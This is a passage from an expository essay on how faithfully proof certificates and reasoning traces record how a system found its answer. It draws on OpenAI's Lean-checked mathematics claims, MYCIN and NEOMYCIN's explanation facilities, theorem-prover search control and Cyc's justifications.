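A Lean proof may also be a translation of a write-up, made after the solution was found. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, this was the order for ten results the company obtained with its Astra model. The model found the solutions, people used it to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised them.

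In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing effort per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results have a complete Lean certificate, while only ten results come with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. They rightly object to OpenAI's calling these summaries "reasoning traces". A summary of attempts leaves out most of the search, and readers have no fuller log to check it against. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and failed to solve roughly ten for every one it solved.

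#### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

On December 4, 2026, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, with no kinks in either direction. A space that matches the sphere continuously but not smoothly is called an exotic sphere, and one example refutes the conjecture.

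The papers follow two routes. Each computes an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two spaces that match smoothly, and finds that it differs. The lead paper takes its invariant from knot theory. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* that this invariant, the skein lasagna module, is one-dimensional for the standard sphere and infinite-dimensional for the new ones. The second route counts "nonabelian monopoles", solutions to a family of equations from mathematical physics. One paper on that route also calculates the Yamabe invariant, a measure of curvature, which is positive for the standard sphere and exactly −8√2π (about −35.5) for an exotic one.

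The Lean proof uses monopoles and covers much less than the papers. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), the formal statement is that not every smooth four-dimensional space of the right general shape matches the sphere smoothly. The proof gives one counterexample. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the Lean target does not cover the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres or the exact Yamabe value.

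OpenAI had not run Lean on the proof when it added the files to its public collection. A third-party site ran it the next day. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) reports that the build took 74 minutes and showed no unfinished steps and no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. An outsider could therefore confirm the theorem without OpenAI's help or any knowledge of the model.

The kernel certifies a statement written in Lean, and a person still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the famous conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that a mistake there triggers no error and leaves "a theorem that is true and off target". This is the test of fidelity of wording, applied to the question instead of the explanation. For the Poincaré result, OpenAI adapted the statement from one already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics,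 which makes such a mistake less likely than writing the statement from scratch. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) makes a similar point about Lean claims in general, saying that the code is an important signal but that readers should run some tests on AI-written code before relying on it.

OpenAI has disclosed little about how the model found the disproof. The papers name the company as their only author, and it has not identified the model or, as 新智元 points out, said how much computing the result took. The Lean proof cannot show how the model found the result, because the file would be the same whether the model thought of monopoles first or turned to them after the knot-theory argument turned out to be hard to formalise, and however many candidate spaces it tried. The Lean proof may not even match the written argument. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture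 is apparently false!*, describes it as a proof of the monopole route, while Faisal reports that its argument differs from those in all six papers. Both can be right, because two proofs can share a technique but differ in their steps.

The certified proof settled the conjecture. Morrison, a Lean developer and former research mathematician, was most excited by the other route, because it connected the conjecture to the lasagna modules that Morrison had defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. That argument had no Lean proof yet, so Morrison joked that "maybe it is nonsense" and set up a public project to formalise it.

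Formal proofs of older theorems also don't show how those theorems were first proved. A Lean proof of the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, described in FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), mainly follows a book of more than 500 pages by John Morgan and Gang Tian, rather than Grigori Perelman's own three papers, which total fewer than 70 pages. A reader of the Lean code therefore sees the argument as later mathematicians reorganised it. Readers who want to know how people and AI agents share the work of such a project have to turn to an ordinary paper, such as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the human interventions behind a formalisation of the same theorem.

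How a proof was found can matter a great deal to the people involved. OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, and said that Lean had certified the proof. Scientific American wrote that this all but guaranteed the proof was correct. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one, which OpenAI denied. Lean's check can't show who is right, because the kernel would accept the same proof either way. Settling the dispute would take dated records of what OpenAI's staff knew and what they asked the model to do.

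## Strategy hidden in rule order and search control

A proof certificate need not record how a program reached its result, but the designers of MYCIN wanted explanations that did. MYCIN was a Stanford program that questioned doctors about patients with infections such as meningitis and recommended drugs. It worked backwards from the choice of treatment through a set of rules that grew to about 500. *Explanation as a Topic* reports a later survey of 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for such a system.

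### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY instead of answering its question. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program prints the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established how the organism stains, what shape it is and how it uses oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence that the organism belongs to the family that includes E. coli. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one goal and replies that it needs the family to identify the organism.

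HOW moves down the chain instead. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the organism's use of oxygen, MYCIN cites rule 27. For the stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a "history tree" that listed every goal, the rules it tried for that goal, whether each rule succeeded, and which condition had failed if it didn't. This is much closer to a search log than to a bare proof trace. MYCIN's answers pass the test of use because the rules it printed were the ones it had run.

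However, MYCIN treated every WHY as a request for the rule that needed the information and the goal that the rule served. Randall Davis, who developed the facility, pointed out that the program lacked the knowledge to answer a doctor who wanted to know something else, such as why the rule was correct or why MYCIN asked this question before another.

### What the author of rule 535 knew

William Clancey discovered how much this left out when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) writes that the explanation facility could do surprisingly little for a student. One of his examples is rule 535, which has five conditions, or clauses, and a conclusion. Clancey and Letsinger (1981) analyze a nearly identical rule in *NEOMYCIN*. The right-hand column below combines the two papers' accounts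 of what lay behind each line.

| What MYCIN prints | What the rule's author knew |
|---|---|
| 1. The infection that needs treatment is meningitis | Settle the general diagnosis before the specific one |
| 2. Only circumstantial evidence is available | A companion rule covers patients with laboratory evidence, and gives alcoholism less weight |
| 3. The meningitis is bacterial | Settle this before considering particular bacteria |
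| 4. The patient is over 17 | Don't ask whether a child is an alcoholic |
| 5. The patient is an alcoholic | This is the evidence the rule is about |
| Then the cause may be Diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3) or E. coli (0.2) | Alcoholics may inhale secretions that carry bacteria from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and they are more vulnerable to infection |

The numbers in the conclusion measure the strength of the evidence.

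The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but it did in MYCIN, because the program checked them from the top and stopped at the first one that failed. Putting clause 1 before clause 3 made the program diagnose from the general to the specific, and putting clause 4 before clause 5 stopped it from asking about a four-year-old's drinking. If clauses 4 and 5 were swapped, doctors would have to answer such questions, even though the rule would support the same conclusions about each patient.

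The printout does not distinguish these roles. All five clauses look like evidence, so a student could reasonably think that being older than 17 is evidence for Diplococcus. MYCIN also could not explain why it established meningitis before asking whether the meningitis was bacterial. It contained no statement that Diplococcus is a bacterium, so it had no general-to-specific ordering to report.

Clause 4 was there to save a question, but it could also affect the diagnosis. If a 16-year-old patient is an alcoholic, the rule fails at the age check, so MYCIN never asks about alcohol for this rule and loses the evidence the rule would have contributed. Clancey noted that the link between age and alcoholism isn't true by definition and suggested that such links should carry a degree of certainty.

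The order of the rules themselves, by contrast, had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, which Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, called "fixed, but completely arbitrary". If rule 535, which concerns alcoholism, comes before rule 543, which concerns steroids, the program considers alcoholism first. A student who asks why should be told about the order of entry, because a medical reason would be plausible but false.

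Clancey also complained that MYCIN could not justify its rules. One rule ruled out tetracycline for children under eight because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but the program did not include that reason. A doctor who knows it can break the rule when an infection threatens a child's life.

That is a serious gap in a teaching program, but it does not make MYCIN's explanations unfaithful. The engine never used the facts about teeth, so an accurate record of its work should leave them out. Clause order did affect what the engine did, and an explanation that omits the purpose of that order is an incomplete account of the run. Swartout later built XPLAIN to try to supply the missing justifications. Even the experts might have struggled to supply them, since Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why rules they followed were correct.

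### When several rules share the credit

Most of MYCIN's rules gave evidence for a conclusion without proving it. Each such rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1, where 1 meant certainly true, −1 certainly false, and 0 no evidence either way. When a rule applied, MYCIN multiplied that factor by the certainty of the rule's least certain condition.

Suppose two rules support the conclusion that the organism is E. coli, one at 0.6 and the other at 0.4. MYCIN combines positive values X and Y with the formula

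X + Y(1 − X)

which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The second rule closes 40% of the gap between 0.6 and certainty. The result is the same in the other order, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 is also 0.76.

Both rules contribute to the 0.76, and how much each adds depends on their order. The weaker rule adds 0.16 if it comes second and 0.4 if it comes first. MYCIN therefore had to try every relevant rule instead of stopping at the first success, and a faithful explanation had to list every rule that contributed.

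MYCIN's HOW answers listed the rules that supported a conclusion. In an example from Scott and colleagues, a doctor asks how MYCIN knows that an organism is E. coli. The program names three rules, with running totals of 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74, and adds that the doctor had earlier suggested E. coli with a certainty of 0.3. A reader who subtracts the totals would credit the last rule with only 0.19, which makes it look weak because it came last. Working backwards through MYCIN's formula for combining certainties shows that the rule's own support was about 0.42.

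A doctor could also easily mistake the totals for probabilities and read 0.74 as a 74% chance of E. coli. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original probabilistic definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them.

#### The cutoff at 0.2

MYCIN treated a condition as true only if its certainty was above 0.2. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that the designers added this cutoff to limit the search, and that it was not part of the theory of certainty factors. If the evidence for a rule's first condition is very weak, the rule can't add much support to its conclusion, so investigating the other conditions and asking the doctor more questions would be wasteful.

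The cutoff also affected what MYCIN concluded. Two rules that each support a hypothesis at 0.1 give a total of 0.19, which counts as unknown. A third brings the total to 0.271, and other rules can then use the hypothesis. In a 1976 email to the MYCIN team, Clancey objected to a colleague's plan to build up evidence from many small pieces. He could make sense of the cutoff only if it meant "Above that point I know something; below it I know nothing".

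An early version of MYCIN's combining formula kept separate totals for and against a hypothesis and subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring the total in favour to 0.999, but a single contrary rule at 0.8 reduced the result to 0.199, just under the cutoff, and MYCIN discarded the hypothesis. In about 1977 the team adopted a new formula, which gives about 0.99 in the same case. The cutoff was in the program's code, not its rules, so nobody could have found it by reading the rules.

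Away from the cutoff, the recommended treatment depended much more on the rules in the trace than on the exact certainty factors printed beside them. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor. Rounding to the nearest 0.2 changed the list of suspected organisms in three cases but changed the treatment in none. Allowing only the values 0, 0.5 and 1 changed the list in nine cases, but the treatment stayed the same in seven. One drug often works against many organisms, so a different list did not always call for a different treatment.

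### NEOMYCIN puts the strategy into words

Clancey and Letsinger addressed this problem with a new program, NEOMYCIN, which stored its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical facts. A taxonomy classified diseases into types and subtypes, and the connection between age and alcoholism became a separate rule. The strategy was written as meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. For example, when two possible diagnoses differ in some feature, such as how long the disease lasts, one meta-rule makes the program ask a question that distinguishes between them.

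Because the engine ran on these meta-rules, it could cite them in its explanations. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives an example in which NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient has been in hospital recently. When the doctor types WHY, it replies that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into the patient's medical history, and that it has not yet asked some general questions that could help. MYCIN would have printed a rule about a particular disease. NEOMYCIN's answer is faithful because the strategy it describes is the one that led it to ask the question.

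That answer would have been false coming from MYCIN, which worked through its rules exhaustively. NEOMYCIN kept a changing list of possible diagnoses and used it to choose its questions. Clancey and Letsinger had built a new program whose strategy was easier to explain, rather than finding a better way to explain MYCIN's. Working out what MYCIN's rules meant took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote them.

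The meta-rules also had an order. Some came first for a strategic reason that the program still did not state, such as considering alternatives at the same level of the taxonomy before more specific diseases. Clancey admits that others were in an arbitrary order because his team had no theory of which should come first. Another layer of rules could control the meta-rules, but the order of that layer would then need explaining. Every engine eventually makes a choice without a stated reason. An explanation that stops there is honest if it reports that the choice was arbitrary or built into the code.

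A decade later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) still thought the distinction between strategy, the structure of medical concepts and the support for individual rules held up. He was less sure what it meant to make knowledge explicit. MYCIN's developers could put the age clause before the alcoholism clause, or they could write a separate rule that young children are probably not alcoholics. He asked in what sense the separate rule made the meaning more explicit, since MYCIN did not understand what alcoholism was.

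This is a good objection to the claim that NEOMYCIN understood its strategy, but it matters less to an auditor. An auditor can print, question and correct a separate rule without ever speaking to its author, but can do the same with a clause's position only if they already know why the clause was put there.

Clancey's point about the practical burden of spelling out a rule's conditions is harder to answer. NEOMYCIN had a meta-rule to ask general questions before specific ones. If the designers replaced it with the exact conditions that make this sensible, such as being in a hurry when the specific finding is rare, the program would need to know how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It might also no longer apply the rule in other situations where it would help. Clancey had also come to see justifications as records of why designers had changed a model, rather than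 as objective proofs that a rule is correct. He thought people could construct any number of them for or against the same rule.

### What search control can and cannot change

Automatic theorem provers make similar choices on a much larger scale. These choices, called search control, are which clause to work on next, how long a proof to consider and when to stop searching. If the calculus is sound and the logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises never cancel old conclusions, search control cannot affect whether a conclusion follows. The premises entail every statement the prover derives, regardless of the order in which it works, and later derivations cannot change that.

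Search control can still determine which proof the prover finds. The door's backward engine tries r2 first, so it returns a two-rule proof based on Ada's professorship. Limiting the engine to single-rule proofs would make it return one based on her role as fire warden instead. Both are valid proofs that she may enter.

The search strategy can also determine whether the prover finds a proof at all. If Ada were not a fire warden, the engine with the one-rule limit would find no proof that she may enter, although her right to enter would still follow from the knowledge base. The correct report would be "no proof found within the limit", not "she may not enter". For the same reason, the choice of heuristic made a difference of thousands in the number of problems Schulz and Möhrmann's prover solved, without making any theorem false.

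The same holds when a neural network chooses the clauses, as in Suda's prover. The network's choices can determine which of two available proofs the reader sees, but the finished proof doesn't show the reasons for those choices. An auditor can ignore the network when checking whether the theorem is true, but has to investigate it to learn why the prover cited these premises and not others.

### How a time limit lets Ada in

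None of these guarantees survives once an engine draws conclusions from failed searches. Suppose we add an eighth statement to the door's knowledge base:

- a3: Ada has an overdue safety test.

The door should now stay shut, because Ada is suspended. The backward engine starts as before, and by step 7 of its log it has proved that she may enter the lab. It then checks whether she is suspended. The table compares a full search with one that runs out of budget after step 9. This engine treats an exhausted budget as a failed search.

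| Step | Full search | Search cut off after step 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | call: Ada is suspended (r5) | call: Ada is suspended (r5) |
| 9 | call: Ada has an overdue safety test | call: Ada has an overdue safety test |
| 10 | exit: Ada has an overdue safety test (a3) | fail: Ada is suspended (budget exhausted) |
| 11 | exit: Ada is suspended | exit: Ada is let in (r4) |
| 12 | fail: Ada is let in | |

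The second engine opens the door, and its proof trace has the same five lines as before Ada's test was overdue. The fourth line is still "Ada is not known to be suspended (negation as failure)", which is now wrong because the knowledge base entails that she is suspended. Clark's rule does not permit this step, because the engine abandoned a proof of her suspension just before it would have succeeded.

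The trace still passes the test of use, since the engine did rely on that line. It fails the tests of validity and completeness, the latter because it omits the budget, which determined whether the door opened. If the budget is measured in seconds, running the engine on a faster computer would have kept Ada out.

Rule order now matters in the same way. Suppose the university adds a rule that anyone with unpaid library fines is suspended, and lists it above r5. An engine with a small budget may use it all up looking for fines and let Ada in. If somebody moves the new rule below r5 without changing any statements, the engine finds her overdue test first and keeps her out.

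A related problem arose in a program that Jerry Wallis built, described in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. The program followed chains of uncertain rules and stopped when a chain became too weak to matter. In one example, A supports B at 0.8, B supports C at 0.4, C supports D at 0.7, and D supports E at 0.7. Even if B were certain, E would reach only 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.196. This is below the usual cutoff of 0.2, so a program investigating E needn't ask about A.

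That shortcut is harmless for E, but it may leave C stored as "unknown". Suppose the program later investigates F, which C supports at 0.9. If A is true, C should have a certainty of 0.32 and F about 0.29, which is above the cutoff. A program that reuses the stored "unknown" gives F no support, so whether it concludes F can depend on whether it investigated E first. Wallis's solution was to store with each value how thoroughly the program had searched for it, so that the program could search again more thoroughly when a new question required it.

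Default rules can make order matter even when the engine has unlimited time. Suppose staff normally have weekend access to the lab, trainees normally do not, and Ben is both. One kind of engine applies whichever default it reaches first and treats the result as an exception to the other, so the order of the rules determines whether Ben gets in. Under Reiter's default logic, either outcome is a reasonable set of beliefs, so neither is a logical mistake. But if the trace shows only the default that was applied, Ben will not learn that an equally good rule supported the opposite conclusion.

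Rule order also mattered in MYCIN. Clancey describes rule 86, which suggests two kinds of organism when the program does not know how an organism uses oxygen and the laboratory took the culture more than two days ago. If MYCIN tried this rule too early, the organism's use of oxygen might be unknown only because the program had not yet tried the rules that could establish it. MYCIN therefore held such rules back until it had tried all the others for the same goal. The printed rule does not include this instruction to wait, which makes its "not known" condition reliable.

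An engine can avoid Ada's problem by distinguishing a search that finished without finding a proof from one that stopped early. The university would then have to decide what the door does in the second case. For example, it could stay shut and call a guard. If the university prefers to let people in, the trace can still be accurate without the whole search log. Its fourth line only has to read "the search for a suspension stopped before it was complete".

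## What Cyc's justifications record and what they leave out

Cyc has the three features that made the door's trace misleading: rules with exceptions, time limits, and an order of work that is not among the stored facts. The computer scientist Doug Lenat and a team of about 50 people spent four decades writing common sense into Cyc by hand, in rules such as "If you own something, you own all of its physical parts". Lenat's company, Cycorp, sells Cyc to businesses that need to audit their software's answers.

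Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, write that Cyc produces a "complete, auditable, step-by-step trace" of the reasoning behind each argument it makes, including the source of every fact and rule used in any way. They contrast this with language models, which they say cannot soundly explain their conclusions. They also say that a user who keeps asking "why?" of a trustworthy explanation should reach more and more basic knowledge, ending with first principles and given facts. But the paper's description of how Cyc's engine works makes the claim of completeness hard to accept as it stands.

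### One language for facts, 1,100 programs for using them

Cyc separates its knowledge from its methods of reasoning. Its developers write every statement in CycL, a logical language that they consider as expressive as English. CycL includes first-order logic and also allows statements about other statements, such as what somebody believes or who entered a rule. These statements make up Cyc's "epistemological level". In principle, a general theorem prover could work directly on them, but it would be too slow to be practical.

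Cyc therefore also stores its knowledge in other forms, each with its own code, called a heuristic module, for answering one kind of question quickly. Together these make up the "heuristic level". Cyc had 20 modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One solves sets of linear equations, another applies the quadratic formula, and a third balances chemical equations. The engine gives a problem to the most efficient module that can make progress on it, then does the same with whatever remains until it has an answer or runs out of resources.

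Cycorp's *Heuristic level* defines the heuristic level as the way Cyc "actually" stores knowledge, and the epistemological level as the way Cyc expresses it to users. A trace written in CycL is therefore a translation. According to Cycorp's *Glossary*, one component converts CycL sentences into the internal form and another converts them back. Different sentences with the same logical meaning have the same internal form, so the translation keeps the meaning but may lose the author's wording.

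Many of Cyc's modules came from studying its traces. When Cyc gets the right answers too slowly, the team shows its chain of reasoning to people who do the task quickly and asks how they avoid so many steps. Their answers often lead to a new module, such as the one for balancing chemical equations. The traces must be informative if experts can improve the engine by reading them. But once the new module is running, the old chain no longer describes how Cyc gets the answer, although it is still a valid argument for it.

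### Is Austin in the Milky Way?

Lenat and Marcus use this question to explain the module for transitive relations. "Located in" is transitive because if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. Suppose the knowledge base contains five statements:

- Austin is in Texas.
- Texas is in the United States.
- The United States is on Earth.
- Earth is in the solar system.
- The solar system is in the Milky Way.

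If we treat "on" as "in", a general prover could answer the question by applying the transitivity rule four times, once it had found the right five statements among millions. The module does the work in advance:

1. Before anybody asks, it follows every chain of links and stores each pair of places it connects. The five statements give 15 pairs, ten of which nobody entered.
2. When the question arrives, it looks for the pair "Austin, Milky Way".
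3. The pair is in the table, so the answer is yes. If the pair were missing, the module could report just as quickly that no chain exists.

Such a table is called a transitive closure. It takes up memory, since a single line of 1,000 places would need 499,500 pairs, but it replaces a search with one step. In a similar example from Cycorp's *Technology Overview*, about a dozen links connect "dog" to "partially tangible thing", and Cyc can use a stored closure to conclude in one step that dogs are partially tangible.

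A trace of the Austin answer could show any of three things.

| What the trace prints | What it gets right | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin is in the Milky Way (stored result)" | The step the engine took when somebody asked | Why the pair is in the table |
| The chain the module followed when it filled the table | How the pair got there | That the module did this work earlier |
| A chain rebuilt after the answer | Why the answer follows from the five statements | How the engine reached it |

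The first is faithful to the run but nearly useless to somebody who wants to know why. The other two may look identical, but they can differ if there is another route to the conclusion. For example, the knowledge base might also state that Texas is in North America and that North America is on Earth. The module might then have filled the table using the United States, while the rebuilt chain goes through North America. The rebuilt chain would be valid but would fail the test of use, because the module did not follow it.

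Trying to rebuild the chain could even help detect an out-of-date table. Suppose somebody deletes the link between Texas and the United States, and no other route connects them, but the table still contains the pair. The lookup would still answer yes, but the attempt to rebuild the chain would fail, which would reveal the error if the program reported it. Such mismatches should be rare, because Cyc has a truth maintenance system meant to keep conclusions in line with changing premises.

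Cycorp's own examples look like chains. In a mailing-list message, Cycorp's Stephen Reed (2002) explained that the module for categories works on a graph, and gave the kind of explanation it might produce. In his example, Cyc answers that a dog has fur because dogs are mammals and mammals have fur. A plant doesn't, because no plant is an animal and animals are "the only things I know of" with fur. That careful wording makes clear that the "no" depends on the knowledge base containing no other furry things. But Reed doesn't say whether the module recorded the chain as it worked or rebuilt it for the reader.

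### Supports that stand for a million chains

Cycorp's glossary defines a justification as a list of "supports" that show why Cyc returned an answer. Each support is either a stored statement or a heuristic-level (HL) support. Cycorp's *HL support* describes HL supports as a way to package justifications that are "either impractical or impossible to manifest", and says one HL support can represent thousands or millions of these justifications.

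Numbers that large are easy to reach because alternative routes multiply. With two ways to make each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible chains. It makes sense to package them because nobody would want to read them all, but a reader who sees only the package cannot tell which chain the engine used. If the engine looked the answer up in a table, it may not have used any of them at the time.

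Some of these supports are guaranteed to rest entirely on stored statements, so a user who keeps asking why can, in principle, reach statements with named authors. Other supports represent "reasoning that is implemented in code", and the user can trace those only as far as a program.

That is often acceptable. Cyc uses code to find the number after 7, and readers don't need a list of premises to accept the answer 8. Readers can also check some results without knowing how the module found them, as they can with a proof certificate. If the chemistry module returns 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O, a reader can confirm that the equation balances by counting four hydrogen atoms and two oxygen atoms on each side.

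It is less acceptable when the code contains an assumption about the world, as when the program in Reiter's example took a missing link to mean that Fido was not a reptile. Unless somebody has also written that assumption in CycL, a trace has no author or date to cite for it. Whether Lenat and Marcus's word "complete" is accurate depends on what counts as a step. If a package counts as one step, every step may well appear in the justification. But a justification that includes a support referring to code does not meet their own standard, under which repeated questions lead to first principles and given facts.

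### What Cyc tries first and when it stops

*Guiding Inference with Policy Search Reinforcement Learning* (Taylor, Matuszek and colleagues, 2007) describes three components that control Cyc's search. The Strategist tracks time and memory and interrupts the search if it exceeds a limit. The Tactician chooses what to do next, such as splitting a question in two or looking up a fact, and the Worker does it. The engine also abandons branches of the search that look unproductive. Taylor and colleagues therefore call Cyc's inference sound but not always complete, meaning that it can miss conclusions that logically follow.

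At the time, Cyc's standard Tactician ranked its options by a hand-written formula that took account of the type of tactic, how many answers it would probably produce, and how likely it was to find all of them. The Tactician could also use "Magic Wand" tactics, which almost always fail but are quick enough to be worth trying.

Taylor and colleagues replaced the formula with small neural networks. They trained the networks on 382 questions by keeping and varying the ones with the best scores. For each set of questions, the score was

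−(tactics used) − 10,000 × (questions missed)

where a missed question was one that the standard Tactician had answered and the new one had not. On 381 fresh questions, the best networks from all three training runs eventually scored better than the hand-tuned formula. The experiment left out harder questions, which require Cyc to apply a stored rule that turns one question into another.

A user might care about such training because, under the formula, a network that missed one question could still get a better score than its rival if it saved more than 10,000 tactics on the others. As in Suda's prover, the network's choices could also determine which of two lines of reasoning the user sees. The only indication of why it made those choices is a number between 0 and 1 for each tactic.

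*The Cyc System* (Siegel, Goolsbey and colleagues, 2004) describes learned search control as part of Cyc itself, not just an experiment. It says that an "Experience Based Tactician" learns to favour productive paths, and also that the engine can give complete explanations of its answers. If the component works as described, Cyc could justify the same answer differently in January and June, although nobody had changed a fact or rule. Both justifications could be accurate, but neither would explain the change. Cycorp's researchers were still working on search order a decade later, when Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey (2016) studied ordering heuristics that let an engine reason with all its axioms instead of a small selection.

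Cyc could explain some of its strategy in the way NEOMYCIN did. CycL can express what the engine is trying to do and why, and Cycorp estimates in its overview that Cyc spends 9% of its time on rules about which tactic to try and 1% on rules about overall strategy. A trace could cite those rules, but it would be harder to cite the heuristics that Taylor and colleagues found hand-coded in the engine, or the weights of a neural network.

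#### The theorem prover that never answered

Lenat and Marcus write that a general theorem prover is always available as a last resort, at least in principle, but Lenat admits in a footnote that this is no longer true. The team noticed that the prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, over decades. About ten years before the paper, they "quietly turned the general theorem prover off". According to Lenat, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

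Cyc still uses logic, since its modules apply stored rules and combine their results. But a trace written in CycL can look like the work of a general prover even when a series of specialised programs produced it. The footnote also implies that when Cyc finds no argument for a statement, one may still exist that its modules did not find within their limits. Lenat and Marcus add that the engine interrupts modules that run longer than the time they bid for, and does not call those it expects to be too slow.

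### Which language does Fred speak at home?

A missed argument matters because almost everything in Cyc is a default rule, and default rules have exceptions. The steps in Cyc's reasoning are valid, but a conclusion can still be false if an exception applies. Lenat and Marcus call Cyc's reasoning "100% logically sound", while Cycorp's overview says that even deduction in Cyc is not sound, but they differ mostly in how they use the word "sound".

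Cyc therefore gathers all the arguments it can find for and against each possible answer, then uses further rules to decide which arguments to prefer. In Lenat and Marcus's example, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in the city of Vitoria, and Cyc has three arguments about his home language.

| Premise | Conclusion about Fred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home | He speaks Spanish | Loses to the argument about Vitoria |
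| Most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque | He speaks Basque | Preferred |
| Comparatively few people speak Basque | He doesn't speak Basque | Loses to the argument about Vitoria |

This ranking follows the rule that more specific arguments beat more general ones. Lenat and Marcus promise a trace of the reasoning behind each argument, but they do not say whether Cyc also prints its reasons for choosing one argument over another. Without those reasons, Fred could read three accurate traces and still not know why Cyc concluded that he speaks Basque.

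Adding the line "the more specific argument wins" would help but would still leave something out. The residents of Vitoria aren't a subgroup of Spaniards, because some of them are foreigners. Cyc must have some way to decide that living in Vitoria is more specific than being Spanish, and an auditor would want to see it. Other preference rules can conflict. Lenat and Marcus mention that people tend to prefer recent arguments to old ones and experts' arguments to novices'. If Cyc followed both rules, it would need a third to choose between an expert's old argument and a novice's new one.

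Sometimes only the ranking of arguments explains Cyc's result. According to Cycorp's overview, when strong arguments on both sides can't be compared, Cyc accepts neither the statement nor its negation. The traces of the individual arguments could not explain this result, since each argument supports a definite answer.

Time limits can also affect the conclusion. Suppose the engine stops before it retrieves Fred's address. Nothing then counters the argument from his nationality, so Cyc concludes that he speaks Spanish. The trace of that argument contains two true statements, that Fred is a Spaniard and that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home. The trace would be the same if the engine had searched thoroughly and found that Fred lived in Madrid. An auditor would need to know that the search stopped early, as the security officer did when the door's engine ran out of time and let Ada in.

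### What an auditor can rely on

For each statement that a person or program entered directly, Cyc records who entered it and when. Anyone who doubts that most people in Vitoria speak Basque at home can find out where the claim came from and correct it. A neural network has no comparable record for the facts behind its answers. But Cyc's record does not show why a rule is true. Adding an author's name and a date to MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, for example, would not have explained that the reason for the rule was the drug's effect on children's teeth.

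There is also some evidence that Cyc's proofs come from the inference that produced the answer, rather than being constructed afterwards. *Interactive Natural Language Explanations of Cyc Inferences* (Baxter, Shepard and colleagues, 2005) describes an in-memory record of the facts, rules and calculations behind Cyc's successful proofs. Because Cyc makes this record during inference, it is much better evidence of what Cyc used than a proof rebuilt later from the knowledge base. According to Cycorp's overview, justifications also include the inference methods Cyc used, so a trace could identify a step as a calculation or a lookup. But a record of successful proofs leaves out failed searches, including any that stopped too early to find an exception.

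Cycorp also has an "inference browser" that shows trained users more about a query, whether it succeeded or failed, including the rules Cyc used and the contexts it could access. A context, or microtheory, is a group of statements that share assumptions, such as the facts of one fictional world or a client's private data. Cycorp notes that two applications with access to different contexts would probably give very different proofs for the same kind of question. So an auditor comparing two answers needs to know which contexts were accessible, as well as which statements the proofs used.

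Engineers can also check the modules. Because CycL has a precise meaning, they can compare a module's answers with those that follow logically. For the transitive module, they could follow the links one at a time for a sample of pairs and check the results against the table. Cyc's users can save queries as tests and rerun them later. If a module passes enough well-chosen tests, there is good reason to trust its answers, which supports the validity of Cyc's conclusions. The tests give less support to the claim that a trace shows how Cyc reached those conclusions, because a lookup and a long search would pass the same tests.

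Outsiders cannot settle the rest from published documents. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the engine's code and the full list of modules are Cycorp's property, although a textbook by Lenat and R. V. Guha described dozens of modules. Cycorp's *Removal modules*, an entry on the code that answers individual parts of a query, gives a short definition and then stops at a section marked "Content for Cycorp employees only". Someone would need to see the code to find out whether the transitive module keeps its original chains or rebuilds them. A customer could investigate the time limits without seeing the code, by asking Cyc about Fred with a long limit and then a very short one, and checking whether the second answer comes with a warning.

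## Minimal sets of premises as explanations

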